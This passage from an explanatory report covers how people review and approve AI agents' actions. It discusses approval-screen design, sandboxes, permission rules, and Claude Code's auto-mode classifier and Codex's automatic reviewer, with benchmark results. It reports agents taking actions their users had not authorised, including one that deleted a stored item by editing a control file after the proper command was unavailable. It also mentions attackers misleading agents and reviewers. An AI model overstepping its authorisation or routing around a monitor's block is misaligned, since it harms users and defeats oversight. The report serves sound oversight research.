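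In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when they saw the statement of consequences than when they saw the log. The source of the information may explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues' statements were correct and did not rely on the agent's account of its own work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their checklist on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

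For the $900 refund, a tick beside "No delivery scan" should therefore mean that separate software has checked the courier's records. If the tick only repeats the agent's claim that there was no scan, it adds no evidence and could discourage the clerk from checking.

### When only rejection needs a reason

The amount of work each answer requires can also influence the reviewer. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and recommends people for particular actions. An official can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

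The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. One of them, the Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), sets out the steps for each answer. Before answering, the official must check the person's records in the main case system.

| Answer | What the official does in IPIC | How long the case stays on that list |
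|---|---|---|
| Accept | Clicks Accept, then confirms that the case system is up to date | 5 days |
| Reject | Clicks Reject, ticks at least one reason, writes an explanation and confirms | 20 days |
| Hold | Clicks Place on hold, picks a reason, writes an explanation and confirms | Until someone changes the answer |

Privacy International argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that this design pushes officials towards accepting. It points out that officials have to explain only rejections, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping.

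The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC only makes recommendations and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones (*Decision notice*, 2024). It said it has no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the case system.

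The Commissioner accepted this explanation, but the case was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. Neither the ruling nor the manual shows how carefully officials review the recommendations. Privacy International complained to the same regulator in August 2025 about how IPIC uses personal data (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). When Chiusi (2026) reviewed AI in the British immigration system in *Automated Discrimination*, officials were still testing or using IPIC.

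The difference in effort is real but may be smaller than it looks. An official who accepts a recommendation has to do further work in the case system, which could take longer than typing a reason for rejecting it. According to the manual, the explanations are meant to help find faults in the rules and the data, which is a good purpose. But wrongly accepted recommendations would reveal such faults too, and officials don't have to explain why they accept a recommendation.

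The effect of the extra work depends on how much the reviewer cares about the outcome. Suppose rejecting a refund takes the clerk k dollars' worth of extra effort, whether or not the refund is fraudulent. With only two buttons, the clerk should then reject when:

p > (R + k) / (A + R)

If the clerk weighs all of the shop's costs, two minutes of typing (worth $1) raises the threshold only from 1.96% to 2.06%. But if the clerk weighs only personal costs, say $2 in embarrassment for a false approval and 50 cents for a false rejection, the same typing raises the threshold from 20% to 60%, because $1 is large compared with what the clerk has at stake.

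Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they reject an action can also discourage rejection by suggesting that the organisation expects approval. The simplest remedy is to ask for the same effort for either answer, such as one click on a reason code.

The Home Office could test whether its design affects decisions by randomly assigning some teams to explain acceptances as well as rejections. Its managers can already download the number of each under every rule. If those teams' rejection rate rose, the existing design was probably suppressing rejections. The Home Office would then have to check whether the extra rejections were right.

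### Preselected buttons and button order

Pressing Enter activates the preselected button. If that button is Approve, a clerk who presses Enter only to clear the screen sends $900, even though the shop still formally uses management by consent.

Defaults affect many kinds of choice. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was the default, although the size of the effect varied a lot. People may stick with a default because changing it takes effort, or because they take it as a recommendation. On an approval screen, the agent has already recommended the action, so a preselected Approve button would add to that recommendation.

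Hiding an option has a similar effect. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) found that removing the opt-out button from the first page of website consent notices raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Visitors could still refuse, but it took more clicks. The equivalent at the refund desk would be an Approve button next to a "More options" menu that contains Reject and Escalate. People probably care less about cookies than clerks do about refunds, so the effect could be smaller for refunds.

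Preselecting Reject would be safer when a false approval is much worse than a false rejection, such as when an agent proposes deleting a database. For refunds, it would lead careless clerks to turn away honest customers. Leaving every button unselected adds a fraction of a second to each request and makes an accidental answer less likely, so it seems the best choice for most approval screens.

Button order matters mainly because pressing Approve can become an automatic hand movement. Swapping the buttons at random would interrupt this habit, but it would also make clerks who had read the notice press the wrong one. It is better to keep the order fixed and put some distance between Approve and Reject.

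### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Designers can also add effort on purpose to make reviewers think. Features called cognitive forcing functions do this by interrupting quick, intuitive answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants either made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked.

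These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so the designs may do the least for the reviewers who most need them.

A later test suggests that deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined images with help from an AI model. Those who recorded a provisional answer first didn't take longer, but they were less likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

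At the refund desk, the clerk could read the complaint and the tracking history, enter an amount, and only then see the agent's proposed $900. This keeps the agent's figure from anchoring the clerk's estimate, but the clerk has to do the whole job each time. At one minute per refund, 200 refunds would take more than three hours. The shop could use this method only for large refunds or for a random sample. It would be harder to use with a coding agent that runs a hundred commands, because a programmer can't easily guess the next one. The programmer could instead say beforehand which files the task should change.

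Both experiments were short, so they don't show whether people still make a real first judgment after several months or just type any plausible number to get to the next screen.

### Typing, waiting and varied warnings

Typed confirmation requires the reviewer to enter something, such as the name of the database the agent wants to delete, before Approve works. A forced delay keeps Approve disabled for a few seconds.

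*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) tested features of this kind in computer security dialogs. In one experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times before an important part of its text changed. Those whose dialog temporarily blocked the risky answer and directed them to the text were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog. The benefit therefore lasted through many repetitions in a single experiment, but the experiment didn't test whether it would last over months of work.

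Typing "yes" takes effort but doesn't require the reviewer to read anything. Typing "900" makes the clerk notice the amount, which helps if the agent has added a zero, but not if the mistake is about whether the laptop arrived. To choose what the reviewer should type, the designer has to know in advance which fact is most likely to be wrong.

A ten-second delay on each of 200 refunds costs the shop only about $17, for 33 minutes of the clerk's time. If one of the refunds is a $1,000 fraud, the shop breaks even if the delay raises the chance of catching it by 1.7 percentage points. But the clerk may spend those ten seconds looking at another window, and a delay on every harmless request could annoy people into turning the checks off.

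Varied warnings differ from one another in colour, layout or wording. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for variation. The researchers followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about what the apps could access. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing.

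This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than there is for the other features, although three weeks is short compared with a clerk's career. Varied prompts take no longer to answer, but they make screens harder to learn, and users who are used to prompts changing each day may find it harder to recognise a fake one. A varied warning also contains no more information than a fixed one, so it won't help someone who reads `python3 setup.py` closely and still can't tell what it does.

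### Adding a second reviewer

If one clerk catches half of all frauds, two clerks working independently would catch 75%, because the second would catch half of what the first missed. But each may check less carefully because the other is there. If each catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, so the shop pays two clerks to catch about as many frauds as one would alone.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flying task. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to report, and to follow a wrong instruction from it. This fits Olson's explanation of why a second pilot catches relatively few errors.

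A second clerk may cost more than they save, even if the two clerks work independently. Suppose each wrongly rejects 5% of honest refunds, and the second checks only what the first approved. For 200 refunds with one $1,000 fraud, the second clerk saves $250 on average. But the shop loses about $189 from additional false rejections and pays $95 for the clerk's time. If a false approval cost $10,000 instead, the second clerk would save $2,500 and be worth hiring.

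A shop that uses two reviewers for its largest refunds should hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, who will otherwise probably anchor on it. The shop could also give the reviewers different evidence. If one starts from the courier's records and the other from the customer's past claims, a mistake in the agent's summary is less likely to mislead both.

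## Ways to ask the reviewer less often

Clearer screens, forced delays and second reviewers add time to each request. A clerk with one hour and 200 refunds has 18 seconds for each. If the shop could settle 180 of them without the clerk, the clerk could spend three minutes on each of the other 20. The shop would have to choose which 180 refunds no person would see, and accept that some of them will be bad.

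### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

The simplest method is to ask the reviewer only about actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read logs and change files in the user's own project without asking. They must ask before changing anything elsewhere, and before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

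The shop can use the earlier figures to decide which refunds the clerk should check. A check costs 50 cents of the clerk's time and catches half of all frauds, and one refund in 200 is fraudulent. The check therefore pays for itself only if a false approval would cost more than $200.

The shop refunds every fraudulent claim below that line. A customer who works out where the line is can claim $190 for each of five parcels, so the rule should check each customer's total as well as the individual refund. Sorting by reversibility has a similar weakness, because an undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

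### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a part of a computer where an agent can run commands without reaching anything outside it. This limits the damage a command can do, so the agent doesn't need to ask about each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

With a sandbox, the user decides in advance which folders and network addresses the agent can reach. Anthropic says both limits are needed because an agent misled by an attacker could send out the user's private keys if the network were open. If access to files were open, the agent could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

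The shop could get much the same effect by giving the agent an account with $500 a day for refunds. The shop then couldn't lose more than $500 a day, however badly the agent chose.

Nobody checks what the agent does inside the limits, though. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read and damage project files it has permission to change. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also restricts only shell commands (text commands to the operating system), not Claude Code's file-editing tools or the outside servers it connects to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise some of its designs after failures, including some along network routes it had deliberately left open.

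### Rules that users write themselves

In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether ordinary users can protect themselves with standing rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond the task, such as buying $12 travel insurance, posting publicly about the trip and reading the user's private messages.

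The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions beforehand. It let eight through and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

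| | Approving every action | Screening by a model | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because the rules usually left the decision to the participants. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask". Those rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 90% of the unrequested actions that ran.

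It is less clear why this group approved so much. Participants with strict "never" rules weren't asked about those actions, so the people who did get prompts were probably more lenient than average. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions the rules blocked, 60% of the unrequested actions ran in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the risky actions had already been dealt with, but the experiment didn't test this.

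Part of the rules group joined later without random assignment, but the gap was similar among participants who were randomly assigned. The difference from the model-screened group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The money and messages were imaginary. Approving an unrequested action also isn't always a mistake. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

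"Never" would have been the better rule for private data, since the task didn't need any. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". But they couldn't know in advance what would come up, and across all categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task needed.

Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. The study suggests that software could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person and offer to allow those without asking, while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The countdown would be management by exception, so it would protect only users who were watching.

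Rules in plain language also need software that can tell which actions they cover. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 tools into categories from their descriptions. A simulated "never" rule then failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Approving a plan

A programmer can approve an agent's plan once instead of approving forty commands. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people seem to take plans more seriously. A plan can also reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step.

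But the agent writes the plan before it has seen everything. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent could truthfully have written "reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals" as its plan. The attacker's instructions were in a supplier's note that the agent read later, and a user who had approved the plan would have had no reason to look again.

*Waypoint* (2026), which presents a system for approving coding plans, adds that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the existing code. It also cites interviews with experienced developers, who rarely watched an agent while it worked. To review less code, some relied on the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Waypoint therefore keeps the plan and attaches evidence of what the agent did, so the developer can compare the two. This moves some of the review to the end of the task, when mistakes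 may be hard to fix.

### When to stop a long task

An agent could stop for approval at a few well-chosen points, rather than once at the start or forty times along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where those points should be. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the final result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

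The model assigns a time to each part of this routine:

- Confirming is checking whether the result so far looks right.
- Diagnosing is inspecting the steps one by one, from the last confirmed step to the first wrong one.
- Correcting is telling the agent what to do differently.
- Redoing is the agent's time to repeat the wrong step and everything after it.

Each step also has a probability of being right. For any two stopping points, the model can calculate the expected time to get from one to the other, including repairs. It works backwards from the end of the task, choosing at each point the next stop with the lowest expected total time.

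In a made-up example of the trade-off, an agent performs ten steps that take 20 seconds each. Confirming takes 15 seconds, diagnosing takes 2 seconds per step, and the user confirms again after a repair. The table omits the time to explain the correction because it is the same either way.

| | Check only at the end | Also check after step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 215 seconds | 230 seconds |
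| Mistake at step 2 | 414 seconds | 329 seconds |
| Mistake at step 9 | 288 seconds | 293 seconds |

The extra check saves a lot of time if the agent goes wrong early, and otherwise wastes a little.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Stopping where the model recommended, rather than checking only at the end, cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. The time fell by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for late ones. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra stops.

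The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because six of each participant's seven runs in the study contained a mistake. If the shopping agent got each of its eight steps right 87.5% of the time, as the researchers assumed, about a third of its runs would contain no mistakes. More accurate agents would need even fewer stops.

The model also assumes that a person who checks a result can tell whether it is right and find the first wrong step. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 runs. The model counts only time, so it could let an agent that is rarely wrong delete a database without stopping for a check. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

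### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command by default. Many users responded by writing very broad permission rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data or run other commands.

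In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a language model decides whether an action may run. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Later releases start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It checks whether they would destroy data, weaken security, send information outside the user's trusted systems or affect other people's work. It also checks whether the user authorised the action.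 For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flagged. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. The files and web pages the agent has read are also withheld, which makes it harder for an attacker's text to influence the classifier. As a result, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

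A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it stops.

Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, because the commands they allow would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force. A user who has allowed all Python commands therefore gets more checking in auto mode than before, without being asked to approve anything.

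The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

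Few people seem to be that careful, since most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covers only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode. If the safety systems flagged 100 out of 10,000 manual sessions, about six would contain serious harm. If they flagged 300 out of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about seven would, even though the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm is lower in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may contain more work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from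 Anthropic, reports that Claude Code runs nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to leave it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward in four of those seven cases, so it asked the user three times instead of 720.

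In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent stopped Codex in 90.3% of artificial cases where it went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewing agent, and that the agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of auto mode, AmPermBench, which consists of 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment where other people have jobs with similar names. Claude Code proposed 253 actions that would change something, including 142 that would affect something the user hadn't authorised it to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

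Fifty-one of the 115 were file edits, which never reach the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting a stored item, it removed the item's entry from the file that listed the stored items, which had the same effect. Anthropic had exempted edits inside the project because users can review and reverse them, but that reasoning works only for source code, not for a file that controls a running system.

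The classifier did little better on the actions it checked, allowing 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocking 22 of the 69 that were fine. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% with no checks to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. Files that control live jobs also don't usually sit in a project folder.

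In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automated checkers allowed 54% of the unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure is the least certain because it is based on only 24 actions. The checker wrongly allowed 13 of them at first, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions two more times.

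Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help, because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A person other than the user could have made the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only items that belonged to Alex, were in the development area and came from one project. On the same recorded actions, the checkers' misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with these statements, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

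The statements were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, whereas a busy user might leave something out or make a mistake. Still, asking "Whose jobs may I cancel?" at the start looks like a very good use of one question, because the user knows the answer and it applies to every later step.

Some of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. In one run, its checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and allowed 16 of them. A user who has written "only my jobs" probably expects the agent to obey that even when disobeying would do little damage.

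### Whether fewer questions get better answers

Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts make users less safe. Users who tire of them switch off the sandbox, write broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. One person at OpenAI had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off. On this view, a user who gets only three questions a day will think about each one.

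The opposing worry is that users lose track of what the software decided for them. Users see no prompt when the classifier allows an action, so someone who would have objected may find out only when they notice a missing file. The developers who used plans as a substitute for the work had already stopped looking at much of what their agents did.

Whether it helps to have software forward only suspicious cases to a person depends on the share of frauds the software forwards, multiplied by the share of those the person catches. If the software forwards 80% of frauds to a clerk and the clerk catches 90% of those, together they catch 72%, compared with 50% for a clerk who reviews every refund and catches half of the frauds. Screening is an improvement only if the clerk's closer attention to fewer cases raises the catch rate from 50% to more than 62.5% of the forwarded frauds.

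*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* offers little evidence that people review more carefully when they are asked less often. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the prompts for people who were asked about every action, and 70% for people whose prompts a model had screened. The second group had fewer prompts and more reason to be suspicious, yet blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. That difference could be chance, and 18 prompts in a single session may be too few to tire anyone, so the benefit of asking less might appear only over weeks. The study also lends some support to the worry that asking less gives people a false sense of control, since those who set their own rules felt about as much in control as the others but blocked the least.

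Some engineers already review actions more closely when the stakes are higher. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when an agent touches live systems. An engineer at the driverless-car company Nuro checks the agent's comments on a colleague's code before they are sent, and a manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so they may be more careful than most. They also decided for themselves which actions needed human review, whereas a user who accepts the default leaves that decision to the software.

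## How to tell real review from a rubber stamp

A shop can't judge how carefully its clerks review proposals by how often they approve them. Suppose Ana and Tom each review 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful. Both approve 97% of them, but Ana rejects 14 of the harmful proposals and Tom rejects 90.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful proposals caught | 14 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
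| Harmless proposals rejected | 286 of 9,900 (2.9%) | 210 of 9,900 (2.1%) |
| Correct decisions | 96.3% | 97.8% |

The share of correct decisions is not much better than the approval rate as a measure, because a clerk who approved everything would be right 99% of the time and score higher than the other two clerks.

The costs differ far more. At $1,000 per false approval and $20 per false rejection, approving everything would cost the shop $100,000. Ana's mistakes cost $91,720 and Tom's cost $14,200. If each review costs 50 cents in clerk time, Ana's work saves the shop about $3,300 after that expense and Tom's saves about $81,000.

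### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones and how readily they reject proposals. In the simplest model, each proposal raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if that level is above a threshold. The levels for harmless and harmful proposals form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

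Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the reviewer's line. If c is positive, the reviewer leans towards approving. The formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

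Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the two clerks:

- Ana has d′ = −1.08 − (−1.90) = 0.8, and c = 1.5.
- Tom has d′ = 1.28 − (−2.03) = 3.3, and c = 0.4.

A reviewer who rejected proposals at random would have a d′ of zero, whatever their approval rate.

Helping Ana tell harmful proposals from safe ones could save the shop far more than making her more suspicious, which is the fix her high c might suggest. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold for rejecting work, based on how rare errors are and what each mistake costs. With the shop's costs, Ana should reject about 1,090 proposals instead of 300. She would then catch 33 harmful ones, but the shop would save only about $4,000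 because nearly all the extra rejections would be mistakes. If better evidence or training made her as good as Tom, the shop would save about $77,500.

Experiments on AI review often miss this distinction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which can both stay the same while people change how much evidence they need before deciding. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that accept or reject recommendations containing planted errors. It adds that better judgment and greater suspicion have opposite implications for design.

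### What ordinary records can show

The shop usually can't calculate d′ because it doesn't know which proposals were harmful. It does have records of what its clerks did, but each kind of record can be misleading.

A clerk who approves a 100-word notice after one second hasn't read it, but one who takes three minutes may have been on the phone, so a long decision time doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the case. If the interface enforced a minimum time, clerks would mostly learn to wait. Comparing each clerk's times across different cases is more informative. A clerk who spends longer on a large refund to a new address than on a small one to a regular customer is probably reading at least part of the notice.

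Reviewers who actively check an agent's work can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose work contained planted defects, and they resolved 27.8% of them in the first round and 51.4% in the second. One defect made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them, and a sensible test with cancelled charges would not have revealed it. Thirty-five of the extra checks participants ran produced evidence that could have exposed the planted defect, but some participants still failed to deal with it. A log that counted tests would have made some of these failed reviews look careful.

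Edit rates are also an unreliable sign of real review, since a doctor can polish an AI-drafted message without noticing a dangerous omission. If the screen has only Approve and Reject, the edit rate is zero for everyone. A clerk with a high escalation rate may be careful or just nervous.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their review is real, since two clerks who approve everything agree 100% of the time. Two who each reject 3% at random agree on 94% of proposals (0.97² + 0.03²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two clerks who each reject 3% agree on 95% of proposals, kappa is only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even a high kappa may mean only that the agent's summary misled both clerks in the same way.

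Later reversals, such as refunds that turn out to be fraudulent, do show a difference between Ana and Tom. If the shop discovers half of the harmful proposals they approved, it will find 43 of Ana's and five of Tom's. But this may take months, and there will be fewer cases to find if the agent improves. The shop learns of a wrong rejection only if someone complains, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal its batch denials.

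The shop could look for mistakes itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine. It also recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, whereas the Home Office's IPIC tool requires one only for rejections. However, harmful proposals are so rare that an audit of 500 approvals per clerk would find, on average, about four mistakes by Ana and 0.5 by Tom. At three minutes per approval, the audit would take 25 hours for each clerk.

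### Planting known errors

A seeded error gives the same information much faster, because the shop already knows the right answer. Airports have for many years used software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and then shows the screener whether they caught it. This gives supervisors a catch rate and screeners the feedback they almost never get from real bags. The extra targets may also keep screeners alert, since bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection in the laboratory.

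Testing an approval screen needs more care because pressing the button can trigger a real action. The planted refund should go to an invented customer whose account can't receive money, and the payment software should separately refuse to pay it whatever the clerk presses, in case one safeguard fails. Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers avoided this problem by changing only the text on the screen.

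If the clerk escalates a planted refund, the software should record a catch and remove the case before it reaches the specialist's queue. It should also keep planted cases out of the fraud statistics and any data used to train the agent. Some planted cases should be good refunds that look slightly odd, because otherwise a clerk could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual.

Clerks should know that the shop plants errors, but not when. They should learn the correct answer right after responding, while they still remember what they looked at. Planted cases must also look ordinary, since firearms examiners may have answered differently when they recognised a test. The agent's past mistakes are a good source of such cases. A refund of $90,000 for a laptop tests whether the clerk reads the amount, while a delivery scan that the agent overlooked tests whether they open the tracking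 history. A clerk who does well on one of these tests may still do poorly on the other.

Planting errors is riskier when real cases are urgent. A fake question sent to Waymo's remote staff could delay an answer to a car stopped in traffic, so testing staff on recorded scenes outside the live queue would be safer.

### How many planted errors are enough

The catch rate from a seeded test is only an estimate. If p is the true catch rate and n is the number of planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is largest for a clerk who catches half:

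| Planted errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 percentage points |
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

Ten are enough to tell Ana from Tom, because Ana has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more, and Tom would nearly always catch that many. But the shop would need about 200 per clerk to reliably distinguish a clerk who catches 80% from one who catches 90%.

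Perfect scores need caution too, because a clerk who catches 20 out of 20 errors could still be missing up to 14% of such errors in the long run. A 100% catch rate also makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction for this, which adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total. The clerk's 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

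If one proposal in 200 contains a planted error, a clerk who reviews 200 proposals an hour would see 100 planted errors in 100 hours. A programmer who answers 50 prompts a day would need 400 working days to see as many. A software company would therefore have to combine the results of many users, which would show how well people use its approval screen but not whether a particular programmer pays attention.

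The company could plant errors more often, but people find errors more easily when errors are more common. If one proposal in 20 is a planted error, reviewers may catch a larger share of errors during the test than they catch of real errors after it ends.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such tests for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The companies would plant flaws, such as a hidden security hole in code, throughout their agents' work and measure the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers missed. Apollo Research has already tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's automatic reviewer by planting failures, but the paper found no published test of the staff who handle what those monitors flag. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were hired for an experiment, so they don't count as such staff.

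The combined figure is the one that matters for safety, but it doesn't show what to fix. If 30% of planted flaws get through, the monitors may have flagged too few, or the staff may have dismissed correct warnings. To tell which, the company would need to record the stage at which each flaw was missed.

### When an approval stops counting

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft whose first author is a former acting head of a US bank regulator, sets a consequence for poor review. It sorts agents into five autonomy tiers, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. For example, a loan agent checks an applicant's income and credit history but pauses before each change to the bank's records. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

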